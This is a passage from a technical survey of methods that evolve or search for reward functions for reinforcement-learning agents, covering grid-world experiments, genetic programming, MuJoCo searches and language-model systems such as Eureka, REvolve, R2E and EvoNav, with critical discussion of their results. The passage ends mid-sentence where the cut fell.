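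RULE resembles Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they acquired during their lives. Ackley and Littman tested this kind of inheritance in a separate experiment with about a million simulated individuals. According to *Out of Control*, Lamarckian inheritance produced solutions almost twice as good as Darwinian inheritance did on the complicated problems they examined.

Bailey first trained the Ents with hand-chosen rewards, including 0.3 for picking up a coin, even though coins brought no benefit. The population was safe when up to 30 new coins appeared every ten seconds, but at 50 or more it always died out because the Ents spent too much time collecting them. He then gradually increased the supply from 10 to well over 100, testing a slower and a faster rate of increase.

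All populations with fixed rewards died out. At the faster rate, they lasted 5,020 seconds on average without further learning and 7,925 seconds with it. They died out even when the Ents' bodies could evolve. With RULE, 10 of 12 populations survived the faster increase and 8 of 10 survived the slower one. The reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

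The fixed reward function included a penalty of 1 for dying early, and Bailey points out that the Ents could have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins, eating more and having more children. But they kept collecting too many coins and died out before they discovered this. RULE helped by giving them a reward function from which they could learn the better behavior before they died out.

When coins provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for them rose to its upper limit of 1, twice as fast for a strong benefit as for a weak one. All 12 populations survived. When coins were mildly poisonous, the reward fell to 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison, all 12 died out. The stronger poison also arrived at the faster rate, so its strength may not be the only reason they died out. In another experiment, Ents that had never seen coins and had a reward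 of only 0.001 for them continued to ignore useless coins but learned to collect beneficial ones.

In the populations that survived, RULE moved the rewards in the right direction, but some final values were still inaccurate. The reward for poisonous coins was still wrongly positive, though too small to do much harm. As beneficial coins became more rewarding, the reward for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong benefits and to 0.04 with weak ones. If the coins disappeared, these Ents would get little reward for eating the food they then needed.

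When RULE was combined with evolving bodies, nine of 12 populations survived the slower increase in ordinary coins, but none survived the faster one. One surviving population grew sharply late in the experiment, and its Ents again collected nearly every coin. The average reward for a coin in the surviving populations was only 0.03, so Ents could collect many coins without valuing them highly.

Bailey started with rewards that already kept a population alive, trained a policy on them, and chose which outcomes could have a coefficient, so he did not test whether RULE can build a reward function from nothing. Kanagawa and Doya also chose the outcomes, but they started the weights near zero.

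### Paying agents for copies of their genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that a simulation doesn't need to evolve reward functions. Selection favors genes that survive and copy themselves, and a simulation can track those copies. It can therefore reward agents directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes, and the agents can learn how to behave from that reward.

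They argue in part that running an outer loop around the inner one takes a lot of computation. An evolutionary algorithm also discards most of the information in each life because it ignores which actions led to which results, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm can use every step.

They also argue that an evolved reward function lags behind changes in the population. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so when the others learn to hunt or hide better, the behavior that maximizes the agent's fitness changes, and so does its best reward function. Evolution takes generations to correct the old rewards, and the best reward function keeps changing in the meantime. A reward for gene copies would not need correcting, because it would still reward the same outcome.

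The reward has to be based on genes instead of the individual agent, because relatives carry some of the same genes. A simple version might give an agent a reward of 1 at each step for being alive and 1/2 for each living brother or sister. An agent with three siblings would then receive 2.5 per step. If it died to save all three, the reward for its genes would fall to 1.5, but if it let them die, the reward would fall to 1. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the same point when he joked that he would give his life for two brothers or eight first cousins. Abrantes and colleagues use this idea to replace fixed teams, in which agents either cooperate fully or not at all, with families in which how much agents cooperate depends on how closely they are related.

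In two simple simulated worlds, agents that learned from a reward for gene copies were better at surviving and reproducing their genes than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. This supports the claim that learning can find good behavior more efficiently than evolution. It doesn't show that agents learn better from this reward than from an evolved reward function, because no agents in the comparison learned from evolved rewards.

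A reward aligned with fitness may not always teach an agent well. Abrantes and colleagues guarantee only that their reward is aligned with fitness, not that it is the best one for a given learner. Bailey considers a similar reward, a large one for each surviving offspring, and objects that an agent must do many unrewarded things correctly before it receives any of it. A reward for all living relatives would come more often, but it would depend heavily on what the relatives did, so the agent would struggle to tell which of its own actions had helped. Kanagawa and Doya's agents had a similar problem with poison, whose harm appeared only later as a lower chance of surviving and having children. A reward for gene copies could not wrongly favor poison, but an agent with six policy updates in its life might still fail to learn that poison is bad.

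The method also requires someone outside the agent to know which agents are alive and which genes they share. Abrantes and colleagues say their reward is "given by God" and therefore possible only in a simulation. An animal cannot observe how many copies of its genes exist, so it needs rewards for things it can sense, such as sweetness and pain. A robot that doesn't reproduce has no gene copies to count, so its designer must choose another standard. Even in a simulation, the method is useful only to researchers who want capable agents, because it skips the evolution of tastes for food or movement.

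## Searches in which the designer sets the fitness measure

Engineers who want a robot to walk or a program to win a game choose a numerical measure of success, which takes the place of births and deaths in selecting reward functions. They then search for the reward function whose agents score highest on that measure. Most studies of this kind report how well the agents performed, but few examine whether the rewards were right.

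### Thirst, boxes and hidden worms

In 2009, Singh and colleagues built a second world on the grid from the boxes experiment, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each life lasts 75,000 steps, and the locations of food and water vary between lives.

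A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 sets of numbers, and this one led to the most food:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 more per step when it isn't thirsty, although drinking adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst this way, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but these agents valued that state so highly that they ate too little.

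The penalty probably helps because meals are a poor signal for learning to drink. An agent rewarded only for eating has to drink and then reach the food before thirst returns. Even if it walks straight to food five steps away, it can eat on arrival only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). With the penalty, drinking increases the agent's reward immediately.

The reward of 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry has almost no effect on what the agent does, though it looks like a liking for thirst. Only an agent that isn't thirsty can eat, so this combination occurs only when thirst returns during a meal. Thirst returns in one meal in ten whatever the agent does, so a meal is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 on average. A flat reward of 0.55 would produce the same choices, so selection on fitness can't correct the odd value.

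Singh and colleagues show the gains in this world and the boxes world as curves, without totals. Dabney and Barto (2010) give totals for the boxes world in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*. They compared the best of the 54,000 reward functions with a simple hand-made one based on fitness. Their agents, which used a slightly different learning rule, ate 13 percent more food with the reward function from the search.

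The advantage should be larger when agents have to learn before they can gain any fitness. In one version of the boxes experiment, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. Agents with the best reward function spent that time running between the boxes and opening them, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

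Researchers disagree about whether running between the boxes is better than waiting at one. Singh and colleagues chose the rate at which boxes close so that running would be better on average. Dabney and Barto argue that waiting is better, because the box beside the agent is more likely than not to close before the agent could reach the other one. But the two strategies should be compared by meals per step. If every move succeeds, an agent that waits gets a meal about every 12 steps, while one that runs gets a meal about every 10 steps if the boxes are five steps apart and about every 13 if they are ten steps apart. The better strategy therefore depends on how far apart the boxes are. A reward function that encourages agents to use both boxes suits only some environments, and the outer loop keeps it if it does well on average.

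The largest gain came in 2010 from an agent with a faulty model of its world. It lived on a grid of three corridors like the one Sorg and colleagues used, but could see the worm only when it was on the same square. Singh and colleagues gave it a weighted sum of two rewards. One was 1 for a meal. The other was 1 − 1/c for any action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same state. They searched over the two weights and averaged the results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps:

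| | Weight for meals | Weight for novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best weights, an action that the agent last took two steps ago earns 0.49 for novelty, more than three times the 0.147 for a meal. The agent rewarded only for meals usually got stuck. Its model didn't record where it had already looked, so it kept expecting worms where it had once found them. With the novelty reward, the agent kept moving and searched the corridors systematically.

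An agent with the best reward function ate 376 times as much food as one with the fitness-based reward function, but less than seven times as much as one that moved at random, which is a fairer baseline. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need eight or nine steps per worm and could eat more than 1,100 in a lifetime, so in this world a better memory would have increased food intake more than the best reward function did.

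### Programs as reward functions

Trying nearly every reward function is practical only when the function has few numbers to set. If the reward in the food-and-water world also depended on the agent's position, a reward function would need 36 × 4 = 144 numbers. With just two possible values for each, there would be 2¹⁴⁴ candidates, about 2 × 10⁴³.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming to evolve reward functions written in Push, a language whose instructions take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it. For example, the program "thirsty, −0.04, multiply" puts 1 on the stack if the agent is thirsty and 0 if it is not, puts −0.04 on top, and replaces both with their product, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.04 when thirsty. An instruction does nothing if the stack holds too few inputs, so programs still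 run after mutation replaces some of their instructions or crossover joins pieces of two parents. The evolutionary system, PushGP, scored each program by how much food its agents ate across a range of layouts.

Niekum first gave the programs only hunger and thirst as inputs, as Singh and colleagues had done. The best evolved program did better than the best of the 3,240 reward functions because it could use any number instead of a value from a preset list. Programs that also received the agent's position did slightly better, perhaps because food and water are always in corners. The search for these programs had more possibilities to cover and lagged behind until about the tenth generation.

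In two further runs, Niekum added two or four inputs that were just random numbers. This slowed progress only a little, so selection quickly produced programs that ignored them. A program that rewards a random input makes the agent's learning noisier in every life, so selection can act against it. An irrelevant input that rarely varied would be harder to remove.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) name three classes of problem where such a search might be particularly useful.

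- *A range of environments.* The reward function can hold what the environments have in common, such as the usefulness of water.
- *An environment that changes during a life.* What the agent has learned goes out of date, and a good reward function helps it to learn again.
- *Short lives.* The agent has to learn quickly, and a reward for an intermediate step arrives earlier than a reward for the final result.

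In a bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon describes the paper's improvement as statistically significant but slight in a constant environment, and larger when the environment changed or lives were short. This fits Sorg and colleagues' argument that a separate reward helps less as agents become less limited.

*Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning* (Niekum, Spector and Barto, 2011) is a short follow-up that repeats the argument for the method and leaves the results to a fuller report.

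### Simulated robots and video games, 2019 to 2021

Around 2019, researchers began to evolve reward functions for agents that learn with large neural networks. Many newer searches instead have language models write the reward functions.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, tested a search called AutoRL on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An ant, a two-legged walker and a humanoid had to travel as far as possible, and another humanoid had to stand up. Each task came with a hand-made reward that added several terms. For the running humanoid, these were speed and time alive, minus penalties for effort and impacts. AutoRL changed only the weights of the terms in each reward. It used either a simple measure of the task (distance or height) or the total of the original hand-made reward as fitness.

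AutoRL uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which weights to try next. Faust and colleagues call it evolutionary, although it does not mutate or cross its candidates. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time.

AutoRL was compared with two baselines that kept the hand-made reward. One used the learner's default settings, and in the other the same software tuned settings such as the learning rate and the discount. AutoRL beat the default baseline on every task. It beat the tuned baseline on all four tasks with the learning algorithm SAC, but on only two with another algorithm, PPO. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks and largest on the running humanoid, which with SAC traveled 489 percent farther than it did with tuned settings.

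These figures measure the best trained policy from each search, so a lucky training run can make a reward function look better than it is. The tuned baseline had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but new agents trained with the winning weights might not do as well.

Videos, unlike the scores, showed that the humanoid that had to stand up never learned to stand properly, even with the reward weights that scored best under each fitness function. It repeatedly jumped and fell over when the fitness function was the hand-made reward, and rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling, when the fitness function was height.

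Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved the reward formula as well as the numbers in it. Each formula was a tree of arithmetic and logical operations, at most three layers deep, and the trees changed through standard genetic programming mutation and crossover. Fitness was the total score the environment gave at the end of an episode.

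The system had 50 agents. In the MuJoCo experiments, half learned from evolved formulas, and the other half were neural networks whose weights evolved directly, without any reward. All 50 stored their experience in a shared memory that the learners trained on, and the result was the best agent from either half.

On three of four MuJoCo tasks, this mixture did much better than direct evolution alone, so the formulas helped. But when all the agents learned from formulas, they did poorly on all four tasks. In two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher, agents reached the highest possible score with the formulas alone.

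Sheikh and colleagues also compared their mixed system with two methods that received intermediate rewards from the environment. The mixed system did better than the first, which added a reward for curiosity, on seven of eight tasks and about equally well on Catcher. But the curiosity method was a weak baseline on the four MuJoCo tasks, where it never found an effective policy. The second method was IMPALA, an established learning system. For this comparison they used IMPALA's published results in simulated football. Both systems could score in an empty goal. When three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, IMPALA did better, although the agents with evolved rewards were competitive.

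One reason to evolve formulas is that people can read them. The printed example for PixelCopter, in which a helicopter has to avoid obstacles, has 22 operations, whereas the neural networks that produce the curiosity reward have 5,634 parameters. The formula compares trigonometric functions of the helicopter's distances from obstacles. If the names of its operations are accurate, the reward never exceeds a tenth of the number that encodes the agent's action. Sheikh and colleagues do not claim that the formula is interpretable, and it is not obvious from the formula whether crashing is worse than flying on. Its brevity makes it easier to test, but someone would still have to calculate its output in many situations and compare that with the score.

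Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, chose a problem small enough to check every possible reward function. Their agent played Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They divided the screen into three areas: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function assigned every area a reward of either 0 or 1 for each step the ball spent there, so there were only eight possible functions.

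The researchers ran the search for three fitness functions: points won, points lost, and cooperation, measured by how long each point lasted. After every million steps of training, they tested the agents, removed the worst reward function for each fitness function, and added two new ones until none were left to try. For comparison, they trained agents on hand-made rewards based on the score. The table gives averages over eight tests between two and nine million steps.

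| Fitness | Evolved reward function | With evolved reward | With hand-made reward | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points won | 1 behind the opponent | 337 | 361 | 64 |
| Points lost | 0 everywhere | 1,342 | 1,382 | 981 |
| Steps per point | 1 between the paddles and behind the opponent | 187 | 155 | 96 |

The evolved reward for winning did slightly worse on average than the hand-made one, but led 505 points to 482 in the last test. The evolved reward for cooperation made points last 20 percent longer. Muszyński and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of this size could be partly luck.

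The agent that evolved to lose never received a reward, so it cannot have learned that losing is good. It lost more often than a random player, presumably because an untrained network keeps making the same move, while random movement sometimes hits the ball. The hand-made reward for conceding points led to slightly more lost points, but a fitness score alone would barely distinguish an agent that values losing from one that values nothing.

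The reward function evolved for cooperation wrongly gives the same reward when the ball passes the opponent as when it stays in play. A ball that passes the opponent ends the point, which lowers fitness because fitness measures how long points last. The accurate alternative, which rewards only a ball between the paddles, had the same average of 187 steps. After eight million steps of training, the function with the error scored higher, 253 to 181, but a million steps later it scored lower, 223 to 229. The error reduced fitness too little for selection to remove it, and which function scored higher depended on when the search stopped.

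### Following a gradient instead

Dabney and Barto used every step of an agent's life, as well as its final fitness score, to adjust the reward function. They recorded the steps and worked backward from the last one, calculating how each reward had changed the value estimates, how the estimates had changed the policy, and how the policy had changed fitness. From a single life, they could therefore tell whether to raise or lower each number in the reward function that had affected the agent's behavior.

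The method needed much less computation than the near-exhaustive search. In the boxes world, it took 30 lifetimes to find a reward function that produced 3 percent more food than the best of the 54,000 in that search. In the food-and-water world, it took over 100 lifetimes to find a reward function almost as good as the one Singh and colleagues had found. Dabney and Barto measured the method's running time in minutes rather than hours.

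Dabney and Barto's method requires the designer to know the formula for fitness, and small changes in the reward function must lead to small, calculable changes in fitness. The probabilities of the agent's actions therefore have to change smoothly, so the agent can't always take the action with the highest estimated value. The agent also has to achieve some fitness during its life, because otherwise there is no gradient to follow. In the food-and-water world, agents with random reward functions rarely ate, so Dabney and Barto changed the reward function at random after a life without food.

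The search can also stop at a reward function that is better than similar ones but worse than some that differ more, and this happened more often in more complex worlds. In the boxes world, the search found a reward function that worked very well in some layouts and badly in others. The designers had chosen to maximize total performance across layouts, and this reward function had a higher total than one that performed more evenly.

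Dabney and Barto used another small world to test a shortcut, in which the state values one learner has worked out are given to a new agent as its rewards. The new agent did worse than with random negative rewards. It spent its time at one valuable state that wasn't the goal, apparently because it could keep collecting reward there in a loop. The values were accurate estimates of future reward, but when they were used as rewards, the agent received reward at every step for being close to success.

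Sorg and colleagues' gradient method worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead, according to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022). Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn without a model of their environment. Their reward function was a neural network, which suits gradient methods because every weight can change by a small amount.

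Evolution remains the better choice when these requirements aren't met. The fitness score may come from a person's judgement, or from a simulator that gives no information about how to improve the score. The reward function may be a program, in which a change from "if hungry" to "if thirsty" can't be made in small steps. Or the first candidates may achieve nothing, and a population with many different reward functions has a better chance of containing one that works. Evolution is also easy to run on many computers at once, since agents in the same generation can train independently.

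Evolution and reinforcement learning can also be combined. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) evolved the rewards that agents received for point-scoring events in a multiplayer video game, while the agents learned by reinforcement learning. In such a system, gradients train a network with a very large number of weights, and evolution sets only a few reward parameters.

### What a search costs

Suppose a designer evolves a population of 100 reward functions over 50 generations. Testing each candidate requires training an agent from scratch, so the search takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 full training runs. If one run takes an hour, a single machine needs about seven months. With 100 machines, the same computation takes just over two days.

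The search would take ten billion steps at two million steps per training run, the number Faust and colleagues used with SAC. The table compares this with the other searches. The figures are in steps rather than computing time because a step in a grid world takes far less computing time than a step in a physics simulator.

| Search | Reward functions | Training for each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
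| Example above | 5,000 | 2 million steps | 10 billion |
| Singh and colleagues, boxes | 54,000 | 200 lives of 10,000 steps | 108 billion |
| Faust and colleagues, one task with SAC | up to 1,000 | 2 million steps | 2 billion |
| Sheikh and colleagues, one MuJoCo task | 25 at a time | shared | 150 million |
| Muszyński and colleagues, Pong | 8 | up to 9 million steps | up to 72 million |
| Dabney and Barto, boxes | 1, revised after each of 30 lives | 30 lives of 10,000 steps | 300,000 |

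A search that tests 5,000 reward functions with one training each has only a single score for each function. If luck makes these scores vary by 20 percent, a wrong association must reduce an agent's fitness by more than a quarter for a single comparison to distinguish it from luck. Averaging four trainings per reward function would halve this variation but require 20,000 trainings in all.

Designers can save computation by passing the ten best reward functions to the next generation unchanged, with their old scores. This reduces the search from 5,000 trainings to 4,510, but a function that scored well by luck can stay in the population. Sharing experience among agents, as in the system of Sheikh and colleagues, saves much more computation, but each agent's performance then depends partly on what the others have explored.

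The most obvious saving is to train each agent for a shorter time, but this favors reward functions that teach quickly, which aren't always the ones an agent should follow for the rest of its life. In Pong, the agent with the hand-made reward for winning was stuck with its paddle at the bottom of the screen after three million steps and scored no points. After seven million steps it scored 577, more than any other agent in any of the tests. A search that judged candidates at three million steps could have discarded this reward function.

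## Searches in which language models write the reward functions

Most random changes to a program make it worse, but an outer loop has to train an agent to test each one. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly had large language models make the changes instead. The model receives a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables, and writes a reward function as a short Python program. After an agent has trained with this function, the model receives the agent's score, often with a record of how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes a revised version.

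*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from simulated driving. One term of a reward function encouraged smooth driving by giving less reward the faster the car was turning. The language model replaced the speed of turning with the average change in steering, so a car that holds its wheel steady through a bend no longer loses reward. A random mutation could have made this change only by choosing both the right variable and the right operation at once.

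The programs are also fairly easy to read. Their terms have names such as "speed_reward" and "collision_reward", so a person can check the penalty for a collision. That was hard to do with the PixelCopter formula that Sheikh and colleagues evolved, which has 22 operations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to programs that also determine what the agent observes.

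When a language model writes the changes to a reward function, they reflect the model's assumptions about the task instead of being random. If the model always rewards something harmful because it sounds useful, every candidate reward function contains the error and selection can't remove it.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these searches. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions, and an agent trained on each. The search kept the reward function whose agent scored highest on a fitness function, which measured success at the task. GPT-4 then received this reward function with statistics on each of its terms, and wrote variations on it as the next batch. For example, a term that had stayed constant throughout training could not have taught the agent anything, so GPT-4 could rescale or remove it.

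Eureka's reward functions did at least as well as those written by human experts on every task in Isaac, a set of simulated robot tasks, and on 15 of 20 tasks in a second set that required dexterous hands. When Eureka used the weaker GPT-3.5, its reward functions still matched or beat the experts' on most Isaac tasks. Both language models are now long out of date, and newer systems use Eureka as a baseline.

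Most of Eureka's reward functions correlated only weakly with the experts' but led to better performance. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the search can discover counterintuitive principles. Some of the difference may also come from potential-based shaping, because a plain correlation, unlike EPIC, doesn't remove its effect. Nor can the correlation show which of two reward functions is closer to the truth, because the experts' function is only another attempt.

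### A population instead of a single winner

Hazra and colleagues object that Eureka's search is greedy. It continues from the best candidate and discards the others, even those with one excellent term among several bad ones. It can also settle too early on a mediocre design. Because Eureka keeps no population and uses no crossover, it is not evolutionary in the strict sense, although its creators describe it that way.

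REvolve produces seven generations of 16 reward functions and divides them among 13 groups, called islands. To create a new function, it picks an island, favoring those with high average fitness, and then picks one or two parents from it, favoring the fittest. GPT-4 either changes one term of a single parent or combines the best terms of two. The new function joins the island only if its fitness is at least the island's average. Functions occasionally move between islands.

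In one crossover, both parent reward functions added up several terms and limited the total to between −1 and 1. The first parent subtracted 1 for a collision, but its speed term added 1 at the ideal speed, so a car that crashed at that speed got about 0 from these two terms. The second parent subtracted 100 for a collision, which brought the total down to −1 at any speed. The child combined this larger penalty with the first parent's terms for speed and distance.

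REvolve gets its fitness scores from people. In each generation, ten people each watched 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the clip in which the agent behaved better. They also ticked boxes for what was satisfactory and what needed improvement, and a template turned the ticks into sentences for GPT-4. The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, converted the choices into scores. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A, with score σ_A, meets policy B, with score σ_B, the update is

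$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

where E_A is the result that the current scores predict and f is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. Between equals, the winner gains 16 points. A policy with 1600 points that loses to one with 1400 drops by about 24.

These scores are noisy. The 1,400 comparisons in a search cover 112 policies, so each policy takes part in about 25. With this formula, chance alone would spread the scores of equally good policies by roughly 50 points, which makes small improvements hard to select for.

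### Driving, running and opening a door

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on three simulated tasks: driving through a neighborhood for 1,000 steps, running with a humanoid body, and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. For comparison, they used reward functions written by experts, and they gave Eureka the same number of candidates. Each search ran in two versions. In one, people supplied the fitness scores and comments, and in the other, a hand-made formula supplied the fitness and training statistics replaced the comments. New judges then compared the best policies, with these Elo scores:

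| | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve, human judges | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward function | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

With human judges, REvolve led Eureka by 76 points in driving, which corresponds to winning 61 percent of comparisons, and by 29 points in running, which corresponds to 54 percent. Gaps of this size could arise by chance, and each search ran with only two random seeds because one generation took a day or two on 16 graphics processors. But REvolve beat Eureka on all three tasks in both versions, so the advantage is probably real, though modest. In driving, searching with both mutation and crossover worked best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone, which supports the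 argument for keeping more than one parent.

### Does the search need what it is meant to find?

To pick its best candidate, Eureka needs a fitness function that someone has to write. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, since anyone who could write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward function just as easily.

For many tasks this isn't true. The formula for the running humanoid is its average forward speed if it stays up for all 1,000 steps, and zero otherwise. It takes one line to write, but an agent that learned from it would receive no reward until it could already run without falling. The objection is much stronger for driving, where the formula measures the car's speed, its distance from the planned route and whether it collides. The expert's reward function measures much the same things, including the same target speed of 9 to 10.5 meters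 per second, so the formula probably omits whatever the expert forgot about good driving.

The formula's scores were also misleading when Hazra and colleagues used the best reward functions they had found to train new agents in a simulated environment with heavier traffic. REvolve's agent scored 0.68, close to a human driver's 0.75, but it lasted 135 steps on average before a collision or speeding violation ended the drive, while the human completed all 1,000. The formula apparently gave the agent a high score for driving well up to that point.

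Human judges can replace the formula, because people can recognize good driving without being able to define it. In the table above, both search methods did better with human judges than with the formula on every task. More surprisingly, they also scored higher on the formula itself. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the judges' comments gave GPT-4 more information than a speed or a count of steps could. If so, much of the benefit came from better instructions for revising the code rather than from better selection. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because using human judges changed both.

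When people judge an agent's behavior, nobody has to write down the standard for good behavior, but the search still depends on that standard being right. In REvolve, the standard is a person's opinion of a driving clip that lasts 30 to 40 seconds. A dangerous habit that occurs once an hour will rarely appear in such a short clip, and the checkboxes direct people's attention to aspects of driving that the researchers had already thought of.

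### Dividing the work among roles

In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) return to using task metrics as fitness and try to improve the search itself. They point out that Eureka builds only on the latest batch, so if a batch is worse than the one before, Eureka loses the earlier, better reward function. R2E keeps the five best reward functions found so far in an "elite pool". A new one replaces the worst of the five if it scores higher.

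Candidates come from one language model with three sets of instructions:

- The *Explorer* sees the best reward function and another from the pool, and proposes terms that differ from both.
- The *Guardian* makes cautious repairs to the best one, such as rescaling a term that drowns out the others.
- The *Evolver* combines the best one with another from the pool and varies the result.

A search has five rounds of 16 candidates. The first round has no roles. In the second, the Explorer writes 12 candidates, and the Guardian and the Evolver write two each. By the last round, the Guardian and the Evolver write eight each. The search is evolutionary in the strict sense, with a small population, crossover, and mutations that are large at first and smaller later. On a task with a robot hand, the Explorer's candidates averaged 4.9 on the task's metric and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged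 18.8.

In a two-handed lifting task, every candidate reward function in the first round scored zero, so a genetic algorithm would have had no basis for selecting parents. The Explorer could still read the failed code and write something different, and one of its attempts worked well enough for the other roles to improve it.

R2E had the highest average score on all six tasks from the Isaac set and on eight two-handed tasks. Chang and colleagues rescaled the Isaac results so that an agent rewarded only for success scores 0 and an agent given the benchmark's hand-written reward scores 1. RF-Agent, one of the systems they compared, organizes its search as a tree.

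| | Average over six tasks | Without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, formula version | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Chang and colleagues report an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but its scores on the six tasks average 1.97. More than half of R2E's total comes from a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. R2E's perfect score there counts as 8.1 because the hand-written reward did so badly. On the other five tasks, R2E's advantage is consistent but much smaller.

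Chang and colleagues retrained agents with the winning reward function under five random seeds, so one lucky training run can't explain the result. These retrainings don't measure how much separate searches differ, and the difference may be large. When the researchers varied the pool size on a task with a four-legged robot, the score was 3.84 with a pool of 16 and 7.26 with a pool of five. They explain that a larger pool forces the search to use weaker parents. But in another test the best of the first 16 candidates alone had scored 4.83, and a pool that never drops its best member should not end up below its starting point, so luck must account for part of the gap.

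### Cheap checks before full training

*EvoNav* addresses the cost of training an agent for every candidate. Its robot has to cross a square of 12 by 12 meters among up to 20 moving people, and its search has three stages:

1. *Recorded movements.* Eight reward functions evolve for ten generations without any training. Each one ranks ten recorded trajectories in each of 100 situations, and its fitness is the correlation between this ranking and one based on simple rules, which put reaching the goal above making progress, and progress above colliding.
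2. *Short trainings.* Over 16 rounds, a small agent trains on each reward function for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the function in light of the results.
3. *Full trainings.* Over three rounds, a full-sized agent trains on each function for ten million steps, again with revisions.

This requires 24 full training runs instead of the 232 that the same number of rounds would otherwise take. Only the first stage is strictly evolutionary. In the other two, the language model improves eight reward functions in parallel, and they compete only in the final ranking.

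Unusually, the first stage selects reward functions by how they rank outcomes, before any agent has acted on them. By itself, this stage helped little. The robot reached its goal in 89.4 percent of trials with a hand-made reward from an earlier system, CrowdNav++, and in 90.1 percent with the best reward from the first stage. The second stage raised this to 92.9 percent and the third to 93.2. The third stage also reduced collisions from 5.9 to 4.5 percent, but the robot ran out of time in 2.3 percent of trials, up from 1.4.

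The method assumes that reward functions that do well in a stage that uses few resources also do well in one that uses many. The researchers show that scores have similar distributions in all three stages, but this is weak evidence because the distributions could be similar even if different reward functions scored highest in each stage.

The next table compares reward functions in trials where people could change their destination on the way. All the robots had the same network and training method. CARD, another system that uses a language model, filters candidates before training.

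| | Reached the goal | Collided | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++, hand-made reward | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's robot collided least but got in people's way almost twice as much as the robot with the hand-made reward. When people kept to fixed destinations, it got in their way nearly three times as much (8.9 percent against 3.1 percent). One reason may be that the rules in EvoNav's first stage don't include people's predicted paths. Eureka's reward function did worse than the hand-made one on all three measures, so its success on the Isaac tasks doesn't extend to every problem.

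### Training the model that proposes the rewards

In all of these searches, the language model's weights stay fixed, though its instructions may include earlier scores. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DERL, a method that also trains the model that writes the reward functions. This small language model, the *proposer*, writes them for other language models that carry out tasks in text-based worlds or solve mathematical problems.

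The proposer combines a few ready-made scores, called primitives, with numbers and arithmetic operators instead of writing free-form code. Tasks in text worlds have four primitives. g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task. The agent labels each action with its purpose, such as exploring or planning, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ measure how well actions match their labels in the first, middle and last third of the attempt.

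At each step, the proposer writes eight reward functions, an agent trains on each, and the success rate on tasks set aside for validation becomes the proposer's own reward. The update follows the gradient

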